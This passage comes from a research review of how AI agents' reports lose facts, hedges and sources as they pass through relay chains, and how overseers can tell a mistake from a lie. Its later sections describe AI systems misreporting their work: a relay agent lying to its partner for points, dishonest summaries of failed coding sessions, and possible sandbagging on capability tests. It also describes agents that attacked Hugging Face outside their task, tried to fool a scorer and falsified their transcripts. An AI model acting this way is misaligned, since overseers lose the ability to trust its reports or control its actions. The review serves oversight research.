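Different instructions helped much less. When Liu asked writers to revise the old note or to keep a ledger of what they had confirmed and ruled out, the scores hardly changed. Zeng's copying instruction had a perfect record, but Zeng's relays had all twelve facts in front of them. In Liu's games, a rule might become clear only after several lives, and an agent can't copy an observation that an earlier writer left out because it seemed unimportant. A subagent investigating an unexplained software fault could easily be in the same position.

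Liu doesn't claim that losses would be this large in real work, but the games suggest that a chain is riskier when the work is unfinished, because nobody yet knows which details will matter.

### Loss is not constant from hop to hop

The simple chain formula assumes that every relay has the same error rate. For lost content, the equivalent assumption is that every relay removes the same fraction of what is left, so an early measurement would be enough to predict the rest of the chain. The table compares these predictions with the results, using each experiment's own measure of what survived.

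| Experiment | Early result | Prediction for the end | Measured at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghafouri and Ferrara, library story | About 35% after 20 hops | 0.5% after 100 hops | 34% |
| Zeng, small model, prose with copying instruction | 96% after 1 hop | 79% after 6 hops | 82% |
| Zeng, small model, JSON | 80% after 1 hop | 26% after 6 hops | 75% |
| Laban and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% after 2 edits | 72% after 20 edits | 81% |
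| Laban and colleagues, GPT 5.4 | 94% after 2 edits | 56% after 20 edits | 72% |

The assumption roughly fits only the small model's prose. In the other cases it predicts far too much loss, because a disproportionate share of the loss happens in the early steps.

One likely reason is that some details disappear more easily than others. Suppose 17 of 26 details have a half-life of two hops and the other nine never disappear. The count would fall to about 9.5 after ten hops and then hardly change, much like the curve for the library story. The text also changes from one relay to the next. Once a relay has cut an article to 50 words, the next may treat everything left as important. In Zeng's JSON chains, the first relay had to convert a prose brief, while later ones had the easier task of copying JSON.

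Loss can continue even after it slows. In the runs that Laban and colleagues extended to 100 edits, GPT 5.4's score fell from 73% after 20 edits to 59% by the end, with no sign of levelling off. Loss in the library story did level off, perhaps because its relays had so little left to change.

The damage is also uneven, which average curves don't show. Laban and colleagues found that about 80% of the total damage came from the few round trips in which a document lost at least ten points. GPT 5.4 had at least one such failure in 55% of its runs, so many documents came through nearly intact while others were badly damaged. An overseer who reads one report therefore can't assume that it has lost the average amount.

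Short tests can also be misleading, so a company choosing a model for a long chain should test it on one. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits, at 91.5% and 91.1%, but after 20 edits they had kept 48% and 64%.

### Do later systems correct earlier errors?

The problems described so far are mostly omissions and new errors. A chain might still be useful if later relays corrected earlier mistakes, and some developers use a second model for this purpose.

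Zeng tested how long a planted error would last. After the third hop, a program replaced the name of the task's owner with another plausible name, and the small model relayed the message three more times. The wrong name survived to the end in 83–100% of chains, depending on the format. The correct name survived in 86–100% of the chains without the planted error, so the relays copied true and false names about equally well. The error did not noticeably damage the other eleven facts.

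Nothing else in the brief indicated who the owner was, so a relay could have corrected the name only by luck. The result shows that a tidy format doesn't repair errors, but it leaves open whether a relay would catch an error it had some way to detect.

Liu's agents could check the notes they received, because each played the game before writing its own. When a note stated a rule wrongly, GPT-6 Astra's next note corrected it 20% of the time, repeated it 49% of the time and otherwise left it out. GPT-6.1 Sol corrected 16% and repeated 60%. Wrong statements made up only 4–6% of the facts in later notes, and both models carried nearly nine in ten correct facts into the next note.

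Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) report more hopeful results in *Hallucination Cascade*. They had two or three models write successive answers about ten well-known topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each model could see the original question and all the earlier answers. The researchers split every answer into separate claims and scored how poorly each was supported. In chains of three, this hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. They also followed claims from one answer to the next and classed 35% as corrected and 19% as weakened, compared with 21% in which an error persisted and 7% in which it got worse.

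But factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. The two measures can diverge because the hallucination score is an average over the claims in an answer, so it can improve when the answer contains fewer or safer claims. Jamshidi and colleagues classed another 15% of the claims as deleted or "overcorrected", meaning that a later model had removed or spoiled something true. A reader who saw only the better score would not know that some correct information had been lost.

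The improvement could also reflect a change of writer instead of correction, because the main runs appear always to have had GPT-5.3 first and LLaMA-3-70B last. GPT-5.3's average hallucination score matches the average for first answers to six decimal places, and LLaMA-3-70B's matches the average for third answers. When other runs put GPT-5.3 last, its score was 0.326 or 0.338, compared with 0.418 when it went first, and its accuracy stayed at about 0.79. This suggests that reading earlier answers helped, but accounts for only a little over half of the headline improvement. The fall in accuracy may have come mainly from the switch to LLaMA-3-70B.

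Even so, models seem more likely to correct an error when they have independent knowledge of the subject. A language model has probably read a lot about photosynthesis, but it can't have read who owns an invented software task. Most of what an overseer wants to know about an agent's work is also absent from a summariser's training data, such as the fact that two of the 50 billing tests never ran.

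A model may not use the knowledge it has. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) examines debates in which some agents had read a false passage but none was trying to deceive. The agents held discussions rather than passing reports along a chain, but the results show how models respond to a mistaken agent. In debates among five agents, only 10–36% of the misinformed agents that began with a wrong answer ended with the right one. Agents without the false passage usually prevailed by outvoting the others rather than convincing them. When one of three agents was misinformed, its peers adopted its answer in 24–62% of cases where it spoke last, but in at most 17% where it spoke first.

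Becker and colleagues also added a verifier, an agent that listed unsupported claims before the vote. It changed 2–25% of the final answers but never raised accuracy, perhaps because it ran only after the other agents had stated their solutions. A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable worked better, raising accuracy under voting by up to 18 percentage points when all three agents had read the false passage. The warning did not significantly lower accuracy when the passage was true.

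The paper also recounts a 2026 digital forensics test by Trivedi. Models received an examiner's interpretation of file timestamps, which relied on an unsupported claim about how Windows 10 records them. Most models confirmed the interpretation without questioning it, although they had enough knowledge of the subject to challenge it.

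## Lost hedges and sources, and whether readers notice

An overseer needs to know what a report claims and how well each claim is supported. Writers usually indicate the support in a few words. "Probably" marks a guess, "according to the log" names a source, and "I have not run this" shows that something is untested.

A relay that cuts those words can keep every fact and still mislead. Suppose the subagent in the billing example reports that 48 of 50 tests passed and that two did not run, "probably because the test server was down". It adds that it has not checked the server. The orchestrator then writes, "48 of 50 tests passed. Two did not run because the test server was down." The subagent observed the counts but only guessed the explanation, and the manager can no longer tell which is which. A server fault is no reason to reject a patch, so the manager approves it. If the patch itself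 stopped the two tests from starting, the guess has led the manager to dismiss a sign that the patch was faulty.

A score like Zeng's, which counts how many facts reach the final message, would give the orchestrator full marks.

### Strong and weak claims end up sounding alike

Ghafouri and Ferrara tested whether confidence rises at every hop as each relay drops another "probably". They used ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, with the same model, instruction and 100-hop chains as for the library story. The most hedged text called the link between sweeteners and weight "speculative", and the most assertive called weight loss a "mathematical fact". They ran 100 chains for each text and scored the results from 0 (no confidence expressed) to 10 (absolute certainty).

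The ten texts started with confidence scores between 2.4 and 7.2, and all of them ended near 4.4. The range shrank by 87.5%, from 4.81 points to 0.60. Hedged texts gained up to 1.78 points and confident texts lost up to 2.60, so relays do not always inflate confidence. These relays toned down overclaiming more than they firmed up hedging. The difference between strong and weak claims almost disappeared. Texts that began confident ended at 4.54 on average and texts that began hedged ended at 4.29, a gap that is statistically detectable but far too small for a reader to use.

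This difference matters because overseers have limited time for checking. Suppose an agent reports twenty findings. It calls ten "confirmed", of which 95% are right, and ten "possible", of which 55% are right. On average, five of the twenty are wrong. A manager with time to check ten findings would choose the "possible" ones and catch 4.5 of the five errors on average. If a relay calls all twenty "likely", the manager has to pick ten at random and catches only 2.5 on average, even though "likely" is a fair description of the group, since 75% of the findings are right.

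The convergence also makes it hard for an overseer to correct for a relay's habits. If relays always added confidence, the overseer could discount what they wrote. But a text that scores 4.4 might have started as a tentative guess or as a flat assertion, which would need opposite corrections.

The score measures tone, and two texts with the same tone can differ a lot in content. Ghafouri and Ferrara print two of the relayed versions, both of which sound reasonable. One began as a hedged text that mentioned only "scattered observations", called any effect on weight "merely hypothetical" and suggested that preferences "might simply shift elsewhere". After the chain, it cited invented "recent research" and stated that people "typically" make up for the saved calories by eating more later in the day, which the original had not claimed. The other began by calling the results "certain and beyond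 question" and ended as a bland statement that people use sweeteners to manage their weight, without its main claim that sweeteners work.

All ten texts were on one topic, and the extreme ones hardly resemble anything a working agent would write. Ghafouri and Ferrara also say the ten have the same factual content, which isn't quite right, because calling an effect hypothetical and calling it proven are different claims about the evidence. The experiment therefore shows that the relays made the texts more alike in tone, but not which level of confidence would have been correct.

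### Who said it, and who disagreed

Sources can disappear even when a hedge survives. In the original library story, the warning about the budget came from a councilman who had voted against the project, and his 40% figure came from the earlier parks project. The relayed version that Ghafouri and Ferrara later showed to readers mentions neither him nor the parks project, and lists "potential budget overruns of up to 40%" among the library project's risks. The word "potential" keeps some of the doubt, but the report now presents an opponent's opinion as its own assessment and a figure from a different project as a forecast for this one. Someone who simply counted surviving details could count the 40% figure as successfully preserved.

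If the report omits that the warning came from the councilman, its readers can't ask him for his reasons or take into account that he opposed the project.

Ghafouri and Ferrara also studied disagreement more directly, using a text that set out three viewpoints on how organisations should handle personal data. The original attributed each viewpoint to people who hold it, in phrases such as "some observers suggest". After 100 hops, the texts read more like a consultant's framework, often with numbered lists. On average, 0.91 of the three viewpoints survived, though the researchers counted viewpoints by keywords and may have missed some paraphrases. The share of texts that acknowledged a trade-off fell from 100% to 59%, but the relayed texts rarely argued for one side.

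A neutral summary can hide a dispute that someone needs to settle. Suppose one subagent tests the billing patch and concludes that it is safe, while another reviews the code and concludes that it is not. If the orchestrator writes that "the key considerations are test results and code quality", it takes neither side, but the manager won't know that the subagents disagree about whether to release the patch.

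Relays may also drop less obvious arguments. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote texts on two public debates, one about apartment buildings in single-family neighbourhoods and one about a controversial campus speaker. Each text had two strong and two weak arguments. Following the political scientists Chong and Druckman, they counted an argument as strong if it readily comes to mind and people find it relevant. At the end of the relay chain, the texts kept 25% of the key phrases from strong arguments and 14% of those from weak ones. Arguments for and against each proposal survived about equally. When the researchers sent each argument through a chain by itself, the gap between strong and weak nearly vanished. This suggests that weak arguments are dropped more often when they compete with others for space, but with only eight arguments, the direct test of this was inconclusive.

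A weak argument in this sense can be correct, and can be the one that matters. Suppose a reviewer objects that the billing patch is slow, that the code is untidy and that it miscalculates invoices dated 29 February. The last objection is the least likely to occur to anyone else, but it identifies the only fault that will cost a customer money.

### Facts travel without the limits on their use

The chains above had 100 hops, but Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, found a similar loss in a single handoff. They wrote 36 short workplace scenarios in fields such as scheduling, customer support and medical administration. Each scenario contained facts that the next agent needed and phrases that limited how it should use them. Some phrases restricted who could see a fact or barred it from the final report. Others were hedges ("probably", "not confirmed") or attributions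 to a private source ("Alex told me this privately").

One model wrote the handoff, and another scored how well it preserved each fact and each limiting phrase, from 0 (absent) to 1 (preserved). On a sample of 100 items, the second model's scores matched human labels 92% of the time.

| Model | Facts, no strict limit | Limiting phrases, no strict limit | Facts, 25 words | Limiting phrases, 25 words |
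|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.56 |

With enough room, the models kept most of the facts and most of the limiting phrases. When Wang and colleagues limited the handoff to one sentence of 25 words, the models kept nearly all the facts but lost many of the limiting phrases. A larger flagship model did no better under the same limit, scoring 0.98 for facts and 0.53 for limiting phrases.

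Phrases that show how well a claim is supported scored lowest. Under the 25-word limit, restrictions on who could see a fact scored about 0.81 with both GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek. Hedges scored 0.48 and 0.38, and attributions to a private source scored 0.29 and 0.08. These figures are rough because the scenarios contained only 14 hedges and 10 such attributions, but the gap is wide.

Lack of space doesn't fully explain the loss. The original messages averaged only 29 words, so a 25-word handoff could have kept most of each one, yet GPT-5-mini's handoffs were 45% shorter than the originals and DeepSeek's were 64% shorter. Wang and colleagues tested whether models drop limiting phrases because they treat them as commentary and facts as substance. Relabelling the same phrases as instructions instead of context moved the scores by only about 0.07 in either direction.

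Once a limiting phrase is lost, a later agent is unlikely to replace it. When Wang and colleagues gave agents sensitive facts without any limiting phrase, the agents added a caution in only 3 of 40 handoffs.

A vague warning may have little effect even if it is passed along. In another test, the next agent received sensitive information with warnings of different strength. GPT-5-mini disclosed the information in 44 of 48 cases with no warning and in 35 with the advice to "use discretion". It disclosed the information in only 6 cases when asked to consider not doing so, and in 2 when told explicitly that the information was confidential. The other two models showed the same sharp drop once the warning specified what to avoid.

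This experiment was about privacy and its readers were AI agents, so it is only suggestive for human overseers. A relay that replaces "two tests did not run" with "some limitations apply" has kept a hedge, but the manager would find it about as helpful as "use discretion".

### What human readers made of relayed texts

Ghafouri and Ferrara also tested their texts on people. For each kind of content, they recruited about 200 participants through Prolific, an online research platform. Some read the original, and others read a version that had passed through 100 relays and a final rewrite for a human reader. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

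| Text and question | Original | Relayed |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged sweetener text: is the author credible? | 3.78 | 4.42 |
| Hedged sweetener text: is its confidence appropriate? | 3.72 | 4.74 |
| Confident sweetener text: is the author credible? | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| Confident sweetener text: is its confidence appropriate? | 3.65 | 4.41 |
| Library story: is there enough information? | 3.49 | 2.86 |
| Data privacy text: does it present several perspectives fairly? | 5.90 | 4.85 |
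| Campus speaker text: does it present both sides fairly? | 6.46 | 4.46 |

Readers of the library story also answered four factual questions. Those who read the original got 81% right, and those who read the relayed version got 42%.

Ghafouri and Ferrara summarise the results by saying that people found relayed texts more credible and polished but remembered fewer facts. That is a fair summary overall, but nobody rated how polished the texts were. The credibility ratings were for the sweetener texts and the factual questions were about the library story, so the study doesn't show that the same text became both more believable and less informative.

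The credibility result is also weaker than it looks, because the original sweetener texts were strange. One was full of hedges ("perhaps theoretically possible"), and the other presented its claim as an "irrefutable fact". A sensible reader might well prefer a more moderate version of either. The researchers would have needed an original with the right amount of confidence to test whether relaying makes people trust a report too much, but the readers did not see any of the more moderate texts. The relayed versions also didn't make people more willing to use sweeteners.

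Readers of the relayed text got fewer factual questions right mostly because the text left out some of the answers. The relayed library story still gave the project's cost and the share of residents who supported it, and 78% and 88% of its readers answered those questions correctly. It left out the number of new jobs and the name of the councilman who objected, and only 2% and 1% got those right. A reader who said that the number of jobs "was not provided" was correct about the text but scored zero. So the study doesn't show that relayed prose is harder to remember.

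In the published questionnaire, the question about the councilman is who thought the timeline was unrealistic, and the only answers listed are the councilman, the mayor and the library director. If that list is complete, almost everyone who answered after reading the relayed version attributed the objection to someone who hadn't made it. Many probably chose the mayor, the only person that version names. When a text omits the source of a doubt, readers may attribute it to someone the text still names.

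Readers did notice the largest losses. They rated the relayed library story as less informative, and the relayed texts on data privacy and campus speakers as much less balanced. The drop in balance was very large for the campus speaker text (1.78 standard deviations), which is unsurprising because relaying had cut it from more than 270 words to two sentences that named four "pillars" and recommended balancing them. Its readers were also, reasonably, less confident in their own opinion of the speaker (4.61 instead of 5.31).

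Readers had much less to go on when a relay removed only a few words. "Two did not run because the test server was down" reads the same whether the subagent checked the server or guessed. Even a perfectly attentive manager could not tell from that sentence that the relay had dropped a "probably".

Readers may not realise that a model has rewritten what they are reading. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), participants judged whether a research abstract was written by a person, by a language model, or by a person with a model's help. They did no better than chance, and only 3 of their 33 judgements about model-written abstracts were correct. Recognising a model's prose is a different skill from finding its mistakes, so this result doesn't directly show how many errors people catch. It does suggest that an overseer needs an explicit record of which relays handled a report, since the style alone may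 not reveal them.

### From 100 hops to two or three

The billing report passes through only two relays, so results from the end of a 100-hop chain don't apply to it directly. Ghafouri and Ferrara scored the certainty of the sweetener texts only at every tenth hop, so we don't know how much it had changed after two or three. Their readers saw only texts from the end of the chain. After two hops, the library story would probably still have contained many of the details those readers missed.

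Some changes also happen faster than others. Hedges in the library story had a half-life of one hop, so a single relay can remove them, though the story contained only two. The number of viewpoints in the data privacy text fell steeply within the first 20 hops. Framework language in that text built up gradually over the whole chain, so a short chain would presumably produce little of it.

The last step can matter more than the number of hops before it. In another of Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiments, a social media post by someone terrified about a new job went through the same chain. After 100 hops, an AI judge still classed the post as anxious in 96% of runs. The researchers then asked the model to share it with a human reader. This one rewrite reduced the figure to 27%, and more than half of the posts now came across as hopeful. This was a personal post, not a work report, and the same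 instruction had barely changed how many details survived in the library story. But if an agent reports serious concerns about a patch, a summariser that writes for management could tone them down in a single step.

The best direct evidence on short chains comes from Wang and colleagues, who ran 12 of their scenarios through three hops. When each agent received the whole previous message, the score for limiting phrases declined only slightly after the first hop, possibly by chance. When later agents could recall only part of the message, the score fell by 0.38 for GPT-5-mini and 0.28 for DeepSeek between the first and third hops. So a short chain can keep most hedges and sources if each message has enough room and reaches the next agent in full. Agents under a tight word limit can drop many of them in a single hop while keeping the facts. Agents that recall only part of each message can lose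 many within three hops, though in the study they sometimes lost the sensitive fact along with the limit on its use.

### Whether people open the sources

A reader who can't tell from the text that a hedge is missing could still find out by opening the source. Most of the evidence on how often people open sources comes from chatbots and search engines, and the rates are low.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) tracked how a panel of users responded to AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google puts at the top of some search results. Only 1% of visits to pages with a summary led to a click on a source that the summary cited. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when a summary was present and 15% when it was absent. The pages with summaries may have answered easier questions, so the summaries may not have caused all of this difference.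 A manager approving a software patch might also be more careful than these users, since most web searches matter less.

*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) gave participants a task closer to an overseer's job. It asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, without mentioning the references. Even though they were judging accuracy, the students rarely used the references. Rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 12% for clicking on references and 22% for hovering over them. The students were still mostly satisfied with the answers, including those from systems with less accurate references. Twelve students are too few for a reliable estimate, and the chatbots date from July 2025.

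Workplace surveys give a somewhat better picture. In *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026), which covers an AI tool for human resources questions, 52% of respondents said they never or rarely clicked on the sources, and 48% said they did so sometimes or often. These figures are self-reported, and "sometimes" could mean checking the sources for one answer in three or one in thirty.

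Averages also hide large differences between people. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) gave participants six questions and let them consult a chatbot, links supplied by the AI, and other web pages. People most commonly opened the AI's links for none of the questions. 82 people consulted other web pages on all six questions, and 63 never did. The paper takes this as a sign that checking depends on the person, not the question. If so, a company can't assume that its managers will check more when a report needs it, and the quality of its oversight may depend heavily on who is on duty.

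Sources that readers don't open can also do harm. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which sources made people more confident in an AI system's answers. Participants who checked the sources became better at deciding when to rely on the system, though they still sometimes relied on it too much. A link to the test log beside "two did not run because the test server was down" would therefore help a manager who opens it and finds that nobody checked the server, but it may only make the guess look better supported to a manager who doesn't open it.

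## Reports from systems that may mislead on purpose

Every failure described so far could happen without any intention to mislead. A relay can drop "probably" to fit a 25-word limit, and a subagent can misread its log. But a system that had the right information could also report the same false sentence because it suited its aims. An overseer needs to know whether the error was deliberate, because the remedies differ. A longer word limit helps a relay that ran out of room, but it also lets a deceptive relay write a more convincing report.

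### How to tell a mistake from a lie

Suppose the orchestrator in the billing example writes "tests pass" although two of the 50 tests never ran. The manager can't tell from those words why the orchestrator didn't mention the two tests. It may have misread the subagent's report, shortened it carelessly, or left them out because mentioning them would have kept its task from counting as finished.

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines strategic withholding and false reporting in a way that doesn't depend on whether a language model has intentions like a person's. The definition compares an agent's message with what a truthful agent would have sent after seeing the same things. An agent withholds information if its message reveals less than the truthful one, and makes a false report if it sends something a truthful agent never would. Either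 counts as strategic if it raises the agent's own expected payoff while leaving the system as a whole no better off. An innocent mistake can also benefit the agent that made it, so an overseer usually has to apply the definition to a pattern of reports rather than to a single sentence.

The first step is to compare what the relay received with what it wrote. If the false statement was already in its input, the relay didn't invent it. If the input was correct, the relay could have reported the facts correctly, but its failure to do so doesn't prove deception. Zeng's small model lost facts that were in its input, although it had no incentive to.

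The direction of the errors is more informative. If a relay's mistakes were equally likely to make its work look better or worse, there would be only about a 1% chance that at least nine out of ten made it look better. But a lopsided record can also come from habit. A model trained on thousands of coding sessions that end with "All tests passed" may write that phrase too often, whether or not it gains anything by doing so.

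Changing what a system stands to gain from misreporting can help show whether it does so strategically. A developer could give the same system the same material to relay twice, once when a failed test has bad consequences for it and once when it doesn't. Misreporting caused by habit or a reading error should appear about equally often in both runs, while strategic misreporting should be rarer when the system has nothing to gain.

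Another approach is to compare what a model asserts with evidence of what it believes. The MASK benchmark does this to measure whether pressure can get a model to say something it believes to be false. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the developer's published account of how it tested the model). Under pressure, Mythos Preview was honest 95.4% of the time, compared with 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The card has a separate measure for "input hallucinations", such as claiming to have a tool that nobody provided. These are also false reports, but the model may not believe they are false.

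The most direct evidence that a report misleads on purpose is often the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, called a chain of thought. If the orchestrator writes in its reasoning that two tests never ran and that admitting this would fail the task, a misreading no longer plausibly explains why its report left them out. *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025), a blog post on Anthropic's card for that model, describes a case in which the model appeared to recognise an omission as deception and made it anyway. Innocent-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence that a report is sincere, because a model doesn't necessarily write down everything that influences its answer.

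### The principal-agent argument

Rauba and colleagues treat delegation between AI agents as what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent, as an employer does to an employee. They argue that a subagent has information the orchestrator cannot see and may have different aims, so its reports may leave out or distort whatever doesn't serve those aims.

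An incident from July 2026 helps test this argument. During a hacking test at OpenAI, about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the agents' messages, actions and reasoning.

The premise about hidden knowledge is usually true, but an orchestrator can often open the subagent's log, so getting the information may just take extra work. The subagent may also lack the information itself. One of the agents in the OpenAI test found messages it had sent but did not remember, because a reset had erased part of its memory. An agent in that position could give a false account of its own work without hiding anything.

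The premise about different aims needs more support for AI systems than for employees. An employee wants pay and free time whatever the employer wants, but a subagent's aims have to come from its training, its instructions or the other agents it meets. The incident shows that aims can still diverge. The agents had instructions to solve each task by one intended route. An unintended flaw in the test made many tasks impossible that way, and the agents looked for other ways to pass. Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

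Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would help the others. The agents' aims were not selfish in the way the economic argument often assumes, so rewarding each agent for its own honest work might not have removed the motive to cheat.

The conditions were also unusual. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and an estimated 30–40% of the test's targets were impossible to attack by the intended route. A subagent that runs 50 billing tests has much less reason to cheat. The incident shows that an agent's aims can differ from its overseer's, but it gives little evidence of how often they do in ordinary work.

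Even if both premises hold, an agent will report selectively only if doing so serves its aims and it expects to get away with it. The agents in the OpenAI test worked hard to mislead an automated scorer that they believed would read their records. But some of them apologised to other agents for accidentally sending false alarms, and corrected the mistake. An agent that is honest with its peers may therefore still try to deceive its overseer.

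Overseers can also stay uninformed without anyone lying to them. Wijk and colleagues searched the agents' records for attempts to alert a person to the cheating or the attack. They found three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so, and none in which an agent did. Some agents treated reporting as outside their task, and others saw no easy way to reach a person. A company could fix the second problem by giving its agents a place to report concerns, which is much easier than changing their aims.

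### A relay with something to gain

Huang and colleagues tested the argument by giving a relay a reason to misreport. In their simulation, two drones explore a grid whose cells are worth −1, 0, 1 or 2 points. In each round, a coordinator picks four cells and sends them with their true values to the first drone, the relay, which tells the second drone what each cell is worth. The second drone can't see the map, so it chooses a cell based only on the relay's report, and the relay then picks from the rest. Both drones have instructions to maximise the team's score first and their own score second.

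Huang and colleagues ran eight trials of four rounds each, which produced 128 reported values. Of these, 72 (56%) were false. The number of false values per trial ranged from 6 to 12 out of 16.

They print one trial in full, and it shows how the relay gained. This table gives the cell that each drone chose.

| Round | Partner's cell: reported value | Partner's cell: true value | Relay's cell: reported value | Relay's cell: true value |
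|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

In every round, the relay described a cell worth 1 as worth 2 and understated the value of the cell that was worth 2. Its partner acted on the false report each time and took the cell worth 1. The relay ended with 8 points and its partner with 4. If the relay had told the truth, the partner would presumably have taken the cells worth 2, and the scores would have been reversed.

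The team would have scored 12 points, its maximum, with or without the false reports. The reports therefore moved four points from the partner to the relay without lowering the team's score. This was the best possible result for the relay, which had been instructed to put the team first and itself second. The partner also couldn't check what it heard, because the coordinator knew the true values but couldn't contact it directly. The set-up therefore encouraged deception quite strongly. The result doesn't show that relays develop private aims on their own, because the experimenters supplied the aim.

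Some of the 72 false reports may also have been ordinary mistakes, since Huang and colleagues counted every mismatch as false. The printed trial contained nine false reports, and eight of them belong to the four swaps in the table. In the ninth, the relay reported a hazard worth −1 as worth 1, which had no obvious benefit for the relay and could have lost the team points if its partner had gone there. Across all the trials, the most common changes were from 2 to 1 and from 1 to 2, which fits a deliberate strategy. But all eight trials used the same incentives, so we can't tell how many false reports the relay would have made if it had nothing to gain.

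Another experiment in the paper suggests that such rates depend heavily on the instructions. Three AI sellers set prices over ten rounds without being told to cooperate, and Huang and colleagues checked whether prices rose or stayed high. This happened in one of five runs with basic instructions, none of five with added advice to value long-term returns, and three of five when the sellers also had a patient, reward-seeking persona. With so few runs, the differences could partly be chance, but they are a good reason not to treat 56% as a general rate of lying.

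The deceived partner still did better by listening to the relay than it would have by ignoring it. Choosing at random among the four cells in each round of the printed trial would have earned it 2 points on average, half of what it got. The relay's reports kept it away from the worst cells but hid the best ones. This kind of deception is hard to detect from results, because someone who acts on the reports does reasonably well and never sees how much better they could have done with honest ones. A manager could be in the same position with a subagent that reports most faults accurately but leaves out the ones it caused.

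### Dishonest summaries of a model's own work

Most subagents don't have an explicit score of their own to protect, so developers have also tested whether models misreport ordinary work when nobody has given them a reason to.

In one Anthropic evaluation, a model has to summarise a coding session in which tests fail and some features are missing. An honest summary would mention these problems. According to Digital Applied (2026), which cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, compared with 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 4.6% for Fable 5. *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi's commentary on that model's card, also describes a considerable improvement in honesty, especially when the model works as an agent.

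An improvement this large makes a favourable summary much stronger evidence of success. Suppose 80% of coding sessions succeed, a model always reports success when it has succeeded, and every dishonest summary of a failed session also reports success. If 65.2% of summaries of failed sessions are dishonest, a report of success has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. If 4.6% are, the ratio is about 22. In 1,000 sessions, a manager would receive about 130 false reports of success at the higher rate and 9 at the lower. The chance that a reported success was real would rise from 86% to almost 99%.

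Real work may not match these assumptions. The test deliberately uses sessions with clear failures, but a subagent's real problems may be ambiguous. A summary can also hide a failure without claiming that the work succeeded. The rates don't cover other companies' models or Anthropic's later ones. Anthropic published a *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 in July and another *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 in September.

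Calling a summary "dishonest" also doesn't explain why the model wrote it. The model may have hidden the failures to look successful, or it may have followed a habit of ending on a positive note. The damage to a manager who reads one summary is the same either way, but the cause matters more for predicting what the model will do next. If the 4.6% of its summaries that mislead are spread at random, most will concern minor work. If the model misleads mainly when a failure would be embarrassing or expensive, the same rate is much more dangerous.

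A model might also deliberately fail tests of its ability to deceive. thezvi raises this possibility half-jokingly about Opus 4.8, which failed tests of whether it could carry out various underhanded tasks. Failure is still some evidence that a model lacks the ability, since most incapable models would fail too, but this evidence is weakest for the models that overseers should worry about most.

### Using a suspect to investigate

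The investigation of the Hugging Face attack involved nearly all of these problems. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August 2026.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on its hacking test and meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13. The roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how the test would score them. They expected a scorer to read their records, but OpenAI's set-up did not include one that did.

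The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning. Many were millions of tokens long, so three people could not have read them in six days. The investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents often managed large trees of subagents. The analysis used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, and produced well over a thousand pages.

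GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. It was therefore reporting partly on copies of itself, and a model that judges similar models may overlook the same things they do.

**The original records were not fully reliable either.** The agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. Every case the investigators found was a small test and easy to recognise. They think the real share is somewhat higher, because Sol's search missed several cases they knew about. An earlier search for deception had missed the falsification entirely, and they learned of it only on their third visit.

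Wijk and colleagues looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none. They argue that if agents had learned to falsify records without leaving a trace, some intermediate attempts would probably have shown up. This is reasonable, but they relied on Sol to find those attempts. Opening the log can settle doubts about a summary only if the agent couldn't alter the log, which weakens the common assumption in AI oversight that this check always works.

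**Sol made many mistakes that look like incompetence.** One Sol agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. When the investigators asked an agent to search the transcripts for anything interesting, many of its claims did not hold up. The investigators believe that a human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

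Other errors were biased, because Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent submitted a harmful change to Hugging Face's software under a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second Sol agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have *overstated* the problem, because the other agents had approved the change.

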